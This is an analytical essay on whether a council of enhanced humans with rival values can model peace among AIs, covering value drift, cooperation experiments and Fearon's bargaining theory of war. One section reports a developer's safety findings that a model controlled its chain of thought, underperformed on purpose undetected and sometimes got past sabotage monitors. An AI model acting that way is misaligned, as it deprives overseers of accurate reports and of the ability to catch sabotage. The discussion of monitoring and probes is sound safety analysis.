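# Councils of enhanced humans with rival values as a model for peace among AIs

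## The thought experiment and the argument drawn from it

The council of enhanced humans is a thought experiment about whether very powerful agents who want different things can live at peace. It imagines a few people, far more intelligent than anyone alive, who negotiate over how each may use enormous power. If they could avoid war among themselves and spare everyone else, then perhaps artificial intelligences (AIs) with conflicting aims could do the same. The strength of this analogy depends on what keeps the imagined humans from fighting.

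### Two councils

Three enhanced humans each hold a third of the world's industrial and military power. Ana wants wilderness left alone, Bo wants there to be as many happy people as possible, and Chen wants people to honour his religious tradition. Eight billion ordinary people live under these three and have no say in their decisions. Ana, Bo and Chen make a restraint agreement, in which each gives up some uses of their power on condition that the others do too. Under it, Bo builds no cities in the Amazon, Ana does not shut down the farmland that feeds Bo's people, neither of them touches Chen's holy places, and Chen forces his rites on nobody.

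The thought experiment then replaces the council's human members with AIs. This council also has three members, Lattice, Factor and Pulse, with a third of the power each, and the same eight billion people are outside it. Lattice aims to put as much matter as possible into one particular crystal structure. Factor aims to extend a table of the prime factors of large numbers without end. Pulse aims to fill as much of space as it can with one repeating radio signal. No human wants any of these things for its own sake.

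A council in this sense is a small group of very powerful agents who negotiate over how to use their power, with no charter and no police force above them. The eight billion are outsiders in both cases. The council's decisions affect them, but they cannot enforce a claim on it. They can plead with Ana but cannot punish her for ignoring them.

The thought experiment is a composite. Writers on human enhancement and on AI have published several similar ones, and they disagree about what it proves.

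### How much enhancement

Enhancement means raising a person's intelligence far above today's range, by genetic selection, gene editing, implants or other means. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates research into such methods, describes strong amplification as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take someone from average to genius or from genius to world-class genius. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), the goal is many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he puts at one person in 10^12. With eight billion people alive, the chance that even one such person exists today is less than 1%.

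One of these figures is a gain and the other is a level. IQ scales set a standard deviation at 15 points. An average person who gained 50 points would have an IQ of 150, which on the normal curve more than three million people already have. Reaching seven standard deviations above average with a gain of 45 points would require starting at 160, a level found in roughly one person in 30,000. So Ana, Bo and Chen have to be remarkable before anyone enhances them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the race toward superintelligent AI, imagine something similar in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The people they imagine are one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann.

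Nothing available today comes near this. An *FAQ* on weaker methods of amplification estimates that choosing among embryos by genetic score yields close to half a standard deviation, and it reserves "strong" for gains above 2.5. Benson-Tilsen's preferred route is to make a child from a cell whose genome carries a great many variants associated with high IQ. Existing genetic scores explain a little over 12 percent of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that, or slightly more than a third. He calculates that raising a genome's score by ten standard deviations would therefore raise expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. For a child who would otherwise be average, that is roughly halfway to seven standard deviations. The main obstacle is that biologists cannot yet give such a cell the chemical settings on its DNA that healthy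 development needs. The field is also small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, planned grants of $2–4 million for it this year, according to *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026).

The traits that enhancement leaves unchanged matter more to the argument. Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck. He includes judgement, political charisma and even empathy, but not kindness, agreeableness or conscientiousness. On this definition, enhancement as such does not make Ana kinder. She is as kind as she was before, provided that her kindness survives the change, which is disputed.

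The size of the change also limits the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that their enhanced researchers would not have to hold their minds together while growing into something millions of times larger. Superintelligent AI may be that much larger. Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* compares its distance from humans to the distance between humans and ants. Council members at seven standard deviations are still people, which is why peace among them is easy to imagine. For the same reason, their council may be a poor guide to Lattice, Factor and Pulse if those AIs are as far above Ana as she is above an ant.

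### Rival values

The thought experiment depends on Ana and Bo having rival values, meaning that their final aims, the things they want for their own sake, cannot all be fully satisfied together. Bo's aim has no upper limit. However much land he gets, he will want to settle the next empty valley, and Ana wants that valley left empty. They could agree on every fact about the valley and still want opposite things for it. Rival values therefore differ from a dispute about facts, such as whether a cleared rainforest grows back within a century, which more intelligence should help to settle. They also differ from competition for resources. If Ana needs this year's steel for patrol ships and Bo needs it for housing, their conflict ends when the mills produce enough for both.

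The members of the AI council, by contrast, are rivals because they want the same resources. Lattice has nothing against tables of prime factors, but it has a use for the atoms in Factor's computers. If the three AIs had modest appetites, a large enough supply would end the competition, but no supply is large enough because none of them ever has all it needs. Chen may be the easiest member of either council to satisfy. The others can give him everything he wants without giving up much if his tradition asks for some holy places and a day of rest, but not if it requires every person on Earth to worship.

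Enhancement might make everyone wiser without dissolving their rival values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason for this, taken from Yudkowsky, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). An agent can correct a wrong belief when its predictions fail, but a final aim makes no predictions, so it can't be corrected this way. Many different sets of aims can be coherent, and an agent who reflects on its values may settle on any of them. Yudkowsky uses this argument to explain why an AI's aims could end up far from ours. Carlsmith asks which part of it fails to apply to humans.

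Carlsmith's best example is a pair of moral theories. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups have the same kind of bodies and brains, and often the same style of thinking and the same favourite blogs. Their theories mostly agree in everyday cases. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Carlsmith still thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than the proverbial AI that turns it all into paperclips. But he shows that similar bodies, genes and culture don't guarantee compatible aims, and that anyone who says reflection will bring humans together needs to argue for it.

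### The argument in premises

With these terms in place the argument is short.

1. The human council would keep the peace.
2. Certain features of its members, or of their situation, explain why.
3. Artificial agents would have those features, or substitutes for them.
4. So an AI council would keep the peace.

A feature transfers if artificial agents would have it, or something that serves the same function, for a reason we can state. The fact that they would also be very intelligent does not show that a feature transfers unless someone explains how intelligence produces it. The candidate features include skill at bargaining, care for outsiders, a shared evolved psychology, empathy, a common culture and the ability to make promises that others can believe.

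A familiar problem with arguments of this form is that two cases can resemble each other without sharing the feature that explains the outcome in the first. A pond held a skater yesterday because its ice was ten centimetres thick. The pond next to it has the same size, colour and surrounding trees, but these similarities are no evidence that it will hold the skater if a warm spring has kept its ice thin. The conclusion may still be true when the explanatory feature is missing, just as the skater could cross the second pond by boat, but it then needs a different reason, and the first case no longer supports it.

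This creates a dilemma for anyone defending the council. If Ana, Bo and Chen keep the peace because each has a third of the power and everyone would lose more in a war than they could gain, the same balance could easily hold among AIs. But then the argument doesn't need the humans, and one could reason directly about any three agents of equal strength. If the peace comes from something in human nature, such as horror at mass death, the humans matter a great deal, but the defender still has to show that this feature would carry over to AIs. The thought experiment is most useful for features between these two, which we know from human life and which might have a counterpart in machines.

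It also matters whether peace needs all the features or only one. Suppose, for illustration, that there are six features and each has an independent 80 percent chance of transferring to AIs. If peace needs all six, the chance that they all transfer is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent. If any one is enough, the chance that at least one transfers is 1 − 0.2^6, or more than 99.9 percent. Real features are unlikely to be independent, since an agent without evolved emotions probably also lacks human empathy. The more strongly the features are correlated, the closer both results move to 80 percent. Still, a case that lists many grounds for peace is much stronger if each ground is enough alone than if all are needed, and the list alone does not show which is true.

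Several published works that resemble the scene reject the transfer premise outright. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast enhanced humans with AIs. They are hopeful about enhanced humans because such people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and they hold that AIs differ from us in just these respects. The forum essay *Biological superintelligence* goes further, claiming that superhuman minds built on the plan of the human brain would entirely avoid the problem of controlling AI. It includes among such minds software simulations that capture only the coarse structure of a brain. If that is right, the important distinction is between brain-like minds and other minds, and some artificial agents belong in the same group as humans. Lattice, Factor and Pulse, as described, could belong to either group, although their aims suggest that they are not brain-like.

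The premise about the human council also has critics. Nobody has observed enhanced people negotiating, so the argument reasons from one imagined case to another, and any evidence for it comes from people of ordinary ability. A commenter on the forum post *New cause area* (2026) argues that we should fear "unaligned" superintelligent humans as much as unaligned AI, perhaps more, because tribal feeling and bias drive people. The commenter suggests that a philanthropic programme offering free enhancements could make the cognitive upgrade conditional on a voluntary moral one. Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic, but only under certain conditions: the people should start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence should rise slowly, and they should work inside a well-designed institution. Even then, they think it reasonable to worry about a grab for power. In the thought experiment, Ana,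 Bo and Chen have no institution above them and are not described as altruists.

### Three conclusions under one name

To "keep the peace" can mean that the members do not fight each other, that they spare the outsiders, or that the arrangement lasts. Discussions of the scene often conflate these, though one can easily hold without another. Ana, Bo and Chen could end all conflict among themselves tomorrow with a treaty under which Ana clears the tropics of people, Bo settles the remaining land as densely as he likes and Chen writes the law. None of them would attack another, but billions of people would lose their homes. The three might also fight a long war with unmanned fleets in the middle of the Pacific without ever touching a city. And a treaty that suits all three this year may not suit them in thirty years. Bo's extra people work in his factories, so pursuing his aim slowly increases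 his share of the world's power beyond a third.

A feature that explains one of these outcomes may not explain another. Fear of retaliation gives Ana a reason not to attack Bo, but no reason to spare a fisherman, who cannot retaliate. Benson-Tilsen describes a danger of this kind in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He observes that strong moral majorities usually restrain people who depart from their standards. A small group with sole access to a technology that empowers its users may escape that restraint and begin to drift morally. His case for enhancement therefore assumes that the technology is open to everyone, an assumption missing from the council scene.

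Another version of the scene, which comes up in forum debates about AI, takes a single person with admirable values, raises their intelligence and knowledge, and puts them in charge of the world. A sole ruler has no fellow council members to fight, so the remaining question is how everyone else fares. The defence of this version is that a ruler can leave people alone without sharing their tastes. Someone who cares that others get what they want has no motive to suppress a hobby just because they find it boring. This defence relies on the ruler's care for others rather than on bargaining. The version also assumes a lasting peace, because it stipulates that the enhancement makes the ruler act consistently on their admirable values, without the slide into selfishness that power often brings in real people. Ana, Bo and Chen become more intelligent, but nothing guarantees that they will act this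 consistently.

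## Whether enhanced humans would stay human in their values

The argument's first premise is that Ana, Bo and Chen would keep the peace. Anyone who finds this plausible is probably picturing decent people they know, only much cleverer. This assumes that enhancement and power would leave the three with roughly the same aims, and that human values, if they do survive, are peaceful enough. The first assumption would be false if the three underwent value drift, a change in an agent's final aims over time through growth, power, training or self-modification.

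### Why people may be harder to align than AI

Beren Millidge disputes both assumptions. In a November 2025 essay, he argues that aligning enhanced humans, or getting them to act for the general good, would be harder than aligning AI. He imagines enhancement on an industrial scale. At roughly $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars, about what companies spend on AI data centres, would produce ten million enhanced children a year. Everyone else would come to depend on these people's decisions.

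Millidge's evidence starts with ordinary humans. People want power, status and pleasure for themselves, often at the expense of others. Clever sociopaths can plan coups and betrayals, and can behave well while someone is watching. Power and wealth tend to corrupt even people who began with good intentions. Researchers worry that AIs may turn out like this, and he points out that we already know humans can.

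Genetic enhancement adds uncertainty about the far end of the scale. Geneticists learn what a variant does by comparing many people who have it with many who lack it. Even a large sample includes hardly anyone far out in the tail, so they have no data on how a genome like Ana's shapes personality. An experiment would take about twenty years, because the child has to grow up, and the results would vary from one child to the next. Millidge suspects that even clones raised alike would differ because of chance events in development, whereas engineers who have aligned one AI can run exact copies of it.

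Engineers can also pause an AI, restore an earlier version, run copies through different tests, choose what it learns from and alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can restore last year's version of Bo's brain, and children often learn the opposite of what authorities teach them. Millidge asks whether, if people discovered that a tenth of a generation were brilliant sociopaths planning a takeover, anyone should execute them, imprison them for life or brainwash them. He finds all three options dystopian.

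The record of human selfishness counts against the first premise. The shortage of tools counts for less, because nobody is in a position to use such tools on Ana, Bo and Chen anyway. It matters more to the conclusion about AIs, because if engineers can make AIs peaceful by testing and correcting them, an AI council may keep the peace even though a human council would not. That reason for optimism would be separate from the comparison with a human council.

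### How well overseers can read an AI

Millidge's comparison relies heavily on the claim that overseers can read an AI's thoughts. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Millidge calls reading it "easy mode". If future models reason in internal numerical codes instead, he expects overseers to decode them with probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) or have a copy of the model explain them. He thinks the codes cannot be too obscure because they exist to carry information from one step of reasoning to the next.

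Evidence from September 2026 weakens the part about easy mode. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Millidge bases his confidence on the argument that a model's internal codes must be decipherable, but a readable chain of thought can still leave out incriminating information.

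These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But the trend may continue for another reason. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly. The safety experts it cites were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

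Millidge's comparison still holds in a weaker form. Even a less readable AI is far easier to inspect than a person, who knows when they are in a brain scanner and whose scan would not reveal a plot. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought, and probes are one such method. But it now looks like developers can lose the readability of AI reasoning through their design and training choices.

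### Small changes to a mind

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge posted under the name kh, argues that a mind's values depend fairly smoothly on how the mind is built, so a small change in its makeup should produce a small change in its values. People who grow up in present societies mostly have good values, so by this argument moderately modified people who grow up in moderately modified societies should too. An AI would be a much larger departure, because both the mind and its upbringing would be new.

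Biology would also keep the change slow, according to kh. Brain volume is hard to increase, the human gene pool holds a limited stock of variants that raise intelligence, and inventing new ones would be very difficult. People and governments would therefore have time to think about each step before the next. kh adds that shared bodily needs and existing laws would help protect unenhanced people.

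The smoothness assumption is weaker than it sounds. If a mind's values shift by at most K units for each unit of change in its makeup, a change of size d shifts them by at most K × d. The biological limits suggest that d is small, but kh gives no estimate of K. Differences among existing people suggest that K is large in at least some directions. A tyrant and his gentlest subject have almost the same genome and brain anatomy, but they would use an army very differently.

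A defender of kh could answer that the tyrant and his subject still have similar values compared with Lattice, which wants only crystals. That is fair, and it supports the modest conclusion that enhanced humans would want recognisably human things, but it doesn't show that they would spare anyone. In one of kh's own examples, enhanced humans form their own state, make the rest of the planet uninhabitable and kill everyone outside. kh calls this very bad but says it matters that the future would still be human, which would make little difference to the eight billion people outside.

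Changing slowly helps only if someone notices the drift and still objects to it. In *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (2018), João Fabiano, a philosopher then at Oxford, describes a man called Steve who thinks all violence is wrong and is ashamed of his own aggressive impulses. Steve takes a pill that makes him less aggressive, and he then thinks violence is even worse. He still sometimes wonders whether other goods could outweigh it, and he despises himself for this, so he takes another pill. After enough pills, he believes that no number of happy lives can justify the violence on Earth, and he favours human extinction. Steve would have refused a single pill with that effect at the start, but he welcomes each small step because the previous one changed the values he uses to judge it.

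Enhancement aimed at intelligence alone need not start such a chain. But once Ana knows how to alter her own motives, she could do so, and she would then judge the result by the altered motives. A milder drift has already happened among unenhanced people. Millidge observes that most past societies would regard today's values as a terrible decline. That drift took centuries, but no one reversed it, because each generation largely approved of its own values. A drifting council could call its own change moral progress, just as we can call ours.

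Researchers might already be able to get some evidence on smoothness. A commenter on kh's post reasons that if greater intelligence sent human motives in strange directions, the effect should show up at puberty, when new drives appear in a mind that is already fairly capable. Researchers could check whether puberty is stranger in more intelligent children, or whether identical twins differ more in the drives that emerge at puberty than in those that emerge in early childhood. The commenter asks whether anyone has done this but cites no results.

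### Who would be enhanced, and who could correct them

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of why enhancement might make extinction by AI more likely. He considers many of them false or misleading as stated, though some give him pause. Several of the reasons apply equally to a council of enhanced humans.

One concern is that enhancement may make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, little would go wrong, but strength alone would be a disaster. The comparison assumes that wisdom is largely independent of the traits that IQ tests measure. In support, a commenter on the list notes that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the danger from AI. This is thin evidence that intelligence does little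 for strategic judgement, because those people may disagree about the danger or care more about other things.

A second worry is that if there are good reasons to be cautious about enhancement, the people who go ahead anyway will tend to be those who ignore those reasons. Parents who enhance their children may be unusually overconfident or eager to enlist them in a cause, and governments that defy a ban on enhancement may defy other rules too. Some enhanced people may also become antisocial if the public persecutes them. On the council, Ana, Bo and Chen each had to acquire a third of the world's power, and that process probably didn't select for restraint.

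Benson-Tilsen also expects society to be less able to guide and correct unusual minds. Parents, teachers, friends and courts have learned to deal with people of ordinary ability. They may be worse at teaching values to someone like Chen, telling when he is lying or mistaken, giving him peers and sympathy, and punishing him if he does wrong. This undercuts kh's hope that slow change allows correction. The problem is extreme in a council, because Ana and Bo may be the only people able to follow Chen's reasoning. If the three grew up in one close-knit group, Benson-Tilsen's list suggests that they would tend to make the same mistakes and check one another less.

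A large population copes better with bad members than a council does. The commenter who proposed the test at puberty would accept a society in which one percent of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them, but thinks Millidge's ten percent rather high. In a population of a million, one percent would be 10,000 psychopaths facing 990,000 others. A council of three drawn at random from that population would have about a 3 percent chance (1 − 0.99^3) of including at least one psychopath. If ten percent of the population were psychopaths, the chance would be 27 percent. A psychopath on the council would hold a third of all power and face only two others. The odds of having one there would be higher if psychopaths are better than other people at getting power.

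### Ten clones and three rivals

The same commenter would be content to retire and hand the future to about ten clones of himself, enhanced in health and intelligence by two to four standard deviations. Using clones keeps their differences from him small, and having several reduces the effect of chance. If each clone's values differed from his by an independent random amount, the average of the ten would differ by only about a third as much as a single clone's values. He would also edit different genetic variants in each clone, so that no single edit pushed them all in the same direction. But averaging cannot remove an effect common to all ten, and they would all experience being far more intelligent than he is.

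The clones are an easier case than Ana, Bo and Chen because they start from one set of values. The clones' disagreements come from errors about a shared goal, and a vote or a compromise should bring them closer to it. A world of wilderness and a world of cities are different goals, so Bo's plan isn't a mistaken version of Ana's.

Even clones agree only about some aims. If the original mainly wants fewer diseases in the world, his copies can work together on that. But if he mainly wants to be rich and admired, each copy wants this for himself, so the copies become rivals. Carlsmith points out that complete egoists are a standard example of people whose aims conflict even though the same description fits each person's aims. The commenter's plan therefore depends on how selfish he is and how accurately anyone can copy him.

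### Small differences with great power

Carlsmith's argument about human values also gives a reason why small differences might grow. It draws on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Suppose Ana wants ecosystems free of human interference, and her ally Dina wants wild animals to live well. In today's national parks they agree about almost everything, because keeping out bulldozers serves both aims. With unlimited power, Ana would preserve forests as they are, including the parasites and starvation, while Dina would redesign them so that no animal starved.

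Two sets of values can rank familiar outcomes in nearly the same order. An agent with extreme power can choose from a far larger range of outcomes, most of them unfamiliar. If the two rankings diverge there, the best outcome by one ranking may be no better than a random outcome by the other. On this view, Ana could regard a universe run by Dina as little better than one run by a paperclip-making AI.

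The argument's crucial step is that Ana's and Dina's rankings of outcomes diverge, but they need not. Suppose Ana and Dina each score every possible outcome by their own values, and the two sets of scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. If Dina picks an outcome seven standard deviations above average by her values, its expected score by Ana's is 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, standard deviations above average, and Ana would be delighted with it. She suffers only if the correlation breaks down among extreme outcomes, as it does over starving animals. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument needs to say much more about when and why this happens.

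Carlsmith also points out that someone who applied this reasoning without limit couldn't trust anyone else with the future, because everyone else's values differ slightly from their own. They couldn't trust themselves with it next year either, because their values may shift after they read a book or fall in love. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky, whose premises he is examining, accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith takes it as a reason to reexamine the question behind it, which is how much we would like the universe if one agent became a dictator and reshaped everything to its taste. People today live together without having to pass that test, partly because they share some norms and partly because nobody has enough power to reshape the world that way.

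A commenter under his essay raises a related objection. If adding agents with different values to the world were always bad for us, population growth would be too, since each new person has different values and reduces our share of power. Yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion. The commenter allows that things could go badly if the newcomers were warlike or formed a natural coalition against everyone else. But population growth spreads power among strangers who trade with one another, whereas the council concentrates it in three people. The objection therefore suggests that differences in values are mostly harmless when power is dispersed, which offers little reassurance to people living under Ana, Bo and Chen.

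Carlsmith's argument applies less strongly to a council than to a dictator, because no member can reshape the whole world while the other two resist. But it also gives more reason to worry about any shift in power, because even a member with familiar and decent values might do something intolerable with total power.

### Experiments on intelligence and cooperation

Experiments can test a narrower claim, that more intelligent people cooperate more. The best evidence comes from *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019), which uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose separately whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each earns 48 points, and if neither does, each earns 25. If only one cooperates, that player earns 12 and the other earns 50. After every round there is a fixed chance that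 the same pair plays again, and when a match ends, everyone gets a new partner.

Proto and colleagues recruited 792 people at the University of Warwick, mostly students without training in game theory. On the first day, participants took a Raven test, a common measure of general intelligence that involves completing visual patterns. Two days later, those who scored above the median played in one session and the rest in another. Participants did not know how the experimenters had divided them.

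When each round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another, the two groups began by cooperating at similar rates. The higher-scoring group's rate then rose to between 80 and 90 percent, while the lower-scoring group's stayed at about 40 percent. Much of the gap arose because members of the lower-scoring group were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points at once but lost them far more in later rounds. Both groups usually punished defection, the higher-scoring group perhaps slightly more often. In a different game, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups cooperated equally.

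The difference therefore seems to lie in foresight and consistency. The groups gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When the experimenters lowered the chance of another round from 75 to 50 percent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. The payoffs help explain this. At 75 percent, a player who cooperates until betrayed earns more than one who always defects if at least one partner in six follows the same plan. At 50 percent, nearly two partners in five must follow it. More intelligent players respond to such incentives, and if Bo had a chance to end the game by destroying Ana's forces in one blow, intelligence would help him see that too.

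Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, had a less lasting effect. When the experimenters sorted people by this trait, the more agreeable groups began by cooperating about ten percentage points more, but the gap had largely closed by the end. In sessions that mixed people with different test scores, lower scorers benefited and the two groups' earnings tended to converge, so the higher scorers were not exploiting the others. But every player in those sessions had the same power to punish, which the outsiders under a council lack.

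Enhanced humans would know that they were cleverer than everyone else, and knowing who is cleverer can reduce cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) found that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they learned one another's intelligence scores. Higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a second game, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, higher scorers tried to force their preferred outcome when the two players' payoffs were fairly close, but gave way when the payoffs were more unequal.

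All this is weak evidence about people seven standard deviations above average. The experiments compared two halves of a student population, who earned about £20 each and chose between two buttons. The higher-scoring students already cooperated most of the time, so more foresight has limited room to improve the result. The experiments also measured cooperation between players, with no third party to harm. Two firms that fix prices cooperate in this sense, at their customers' expense. The evidence gives some reason to expect Ana, Bo and Chen to keep a profitable agreement as long as they expect to go on dealing with one another, but it doesn't show that they would care about anyone else.

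### Making people more cooperative

If intelligence doesn't bring concern for others, one could try to enhance that concern directly. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that humanity is obliged to pursue such moral enhancement. As Fabiano summarises their case, evolution equipped people to cooperate in small groups, through traits such as generosity, a sense of fairness and a desire to punish cheats. These traits work poorly between nations and among strangers, while technology gives more and more individuals the means to kill on a vast scale. Persson and Savulescu conclude that without better motives we risk destroying ourselves. A council would be the extreme case, since three people's motives would affect everyone.

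Fabiano agrees that the need is real but argues that an obvious remedy, such as a drug that makes individuals more cooperative, could backfire. He cites studies in which the groups that cooperate best internally tend to cooperate worst with other groups. The practices that build solidarity, such as stressing a common identity and punishing defectors, also increase hostility to outsiders. Oxytocin, a hormone researchers have considered as a possible moral enhancer, appears to increase generosity and altruism, but also favouritism towards one's own group.

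Evolution may have tied cooperation with non-relatives to hostility toward other groups. Fabiano describes a model by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who simulated early human groups using estimates of their size and food sharing. In the model, the two traits could evolve only together, and groups with just one of them lost out. This suggests that changing one trait while leaving the other alone would be difficult, though it doesn't prove that they are inseparable in a modern brain.

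Suppressing group loyalty also has a drawback. In the studies Fabiano cites, people with little loyalty to their group are mostly individualists who care about their own gain, and people who cooperate equally with everyone are rare. He still thinks moral enhancement is extremely desirable if it aims at a balanced set of virtues instead of strengthening a single trait.

The effect of making council members more cooperative would depend on whom each of them counts as part of their group. If Ana, Bo and Chen see one another as their group, they may become loyal friends who treat the other eight billion people as strangers. If Chen's group is his fellow believers and Bo's is the people of his cities, the same change could make each of them more willing to fight for his own side.

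## Peace by bargaining among rivals of similar strength

Ana and Bo might keep the peace without caring about each other, because a war would leave both of them worse off than a deal. They only need to want things and be able to work out how a war would affect their chances of getting them. AIs could meet that condition too, so this reason for peace looks like one of the easiest to transfer from the human council.

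### Why a deal beats a war

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that whatever division of land or money a war ends with, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and keep what the fighting destroyed. To explain a war, one therefore has to say why they didn't make that agreement, not only that each side expected to gain from fighting.

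His model has two sides, A and B, dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war inflicts losses worth a on A and b on B. A therefore expects p − a from war and prefers any larger share. B expects 1 − p − b, so B prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + b. Both sides prefer a deal to war if it gives A a share between p − a and p + b, an interval called the bargaining range. Unless the limits of 0 and 1 cut it short, its width is a + b, the total losses from the war, so some deal exists whenever war causes losses.

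Suppose Ana and Bo are dividing 100 units of steel. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose the equivalent of 20 units by fighting it. Ana expects 50 − 20 = 30 units from fighting, and so does Bo. Any division that gives Ana between 30 and 70 units is better for both than war. If her chance of winning were 80 percent, the range would be between 60 and 100.

Ana wants the steel for patrol ships and Bo wants it for housing, but that doesn't affect the calculation. How much they want it does, because Fearon measures the cost of war against what each side would gain by winning. Intense rivalry therefore narrows the range without closing it. If Bo comes to care twice as much about the steel and no more about the damage, the same war costs him the equivalent of 10 units instead of 20, and the range shrinks to between 30 and 60.

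### Secrets and things that are hard to split

Fearon considers three reasons why rational sides might still fail to reach a deal: private information, indivisible stakes and the commitment problem. In a commitment problem, a bargain fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot commit now to keeping it.

Private information can make both sides too confident. Suppose Ana has a weapon that Bo hasn't seen and puts her chance of winning at 80 percent, while Bo has a plan that Ana doesn't know about and puts his own chance at 70 percent. Ana will accept no less than 60 of the 100 units and Bo no less than 50, so no division satisfies both. They could settle the matter by sharing their secrets, but if Ana shows Bo the weapon, he will prepare a defence, and if she only tells him about it, he has no reason to believe her. Fearon proves a version of this: if A asked for less whenever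 B claimed to be ready to fight, B would make that claim whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing from it.

Russia and Japan had this problem in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not have convinced the Russians just by saying so, and revealing its war plans would have reduced its chance of winning.

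People with the same evidence about each side's strength can still make different forecasts because the world is complicated, and Fearon suggests this may cause more misjudgements than secrets do. Enhancement should help Ana and Bo make fewer such mistakes, but it would also make them better at hiding weapons and bluffing, so they might not agree more often about who would win.

Stakes are indivisible if the sides cannot split them. Chen wants a particular hill for a shrine, and Bo wants to level it for housing. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, because one side can usually pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Robert Powell generalizes the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), treating a war over the hill as a lottery with casualties. If Chen has an even chance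 of winning the hill by force, a coin toss gives him the same chance without the casualties. But the loser of the toss still has an army and still wants the hill, so Powell treats indivisible stakes as a kind of commitment problem.

AIs may have an advantage here, because Lattice, Factor and Pulse want matter, computing power and space, which they can divide very finely. Chen can't divide his hill, and his religion may forbid him to decide who gets it by tossing a coin.

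### When one side is growing stronger

The commitment problem is the most serious of the three for a council, because it can cause war even between sides that know everything about each other. Suppose Ana and Bo are now dividing the world's output of 100 units a year, and the winner of a war would take all of it every year. A war would also make each side lose 20 units, once. Ana has an even chance of winning today, but she is building a fleet that will raise her chance to 90 percent from next year on. Both plan four years ahead.

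If Bo fights now, he expects to get 0.5 × 400 − 20 = 180. If he waits, Ana can give him at most all 100 units this year. Next year, 300 units will remain, and Ana could get 0.9 × 300 − 20 = 250 by fighting. She won't settle for less than that, so at most 50 will be left for Bo. He fights now because peace would give him at most 150 in total, which is less than the 180 he expects from fighting.

Both would have preferred to split the output evenly, which would give each of them 200 over four years instead of 180. But from next year, keeping that agreement would bring Ana only 150 over the remaining three years, against 250 from war. Even if she sincerely intends today to keep her word, Bo would be foolish to rely on it. Fearon stresses that the weakening side in such a case fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than an attack by the other side.

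A shorter horizon can keep Bo from attacking. Over three years, fighting now gives him 0.5 × 300 − 20 = 130. Peace can give him up to 140, made up of all 100 units this year and 40 of the remaining 200, since Ana could secure the other 160 by fighting next year. He therefore doesn't fight if he gets at least 30 of those 40 units in next year's bargaining. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes demands that the other can only accept or reject. Ana would then leave Bo with only what he could get by fighting next year, which is nothing, so he would still attack now.

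Powell's general rule for these cases is that bargaining fails if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than the total peace would save. Over four years, what Ana can expect from war rises by 70, from 180 to 250, while a war wastes 40. Over three years, it rises by only 30, from 130 to 160.

Ana may have her own reasons to prevent this war, and she could do so by giving up part of her advantage, for example by handing Bo half of the new fleet. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. AIs might have another remedy if they could read each other's source code and check whether a promise would hold.

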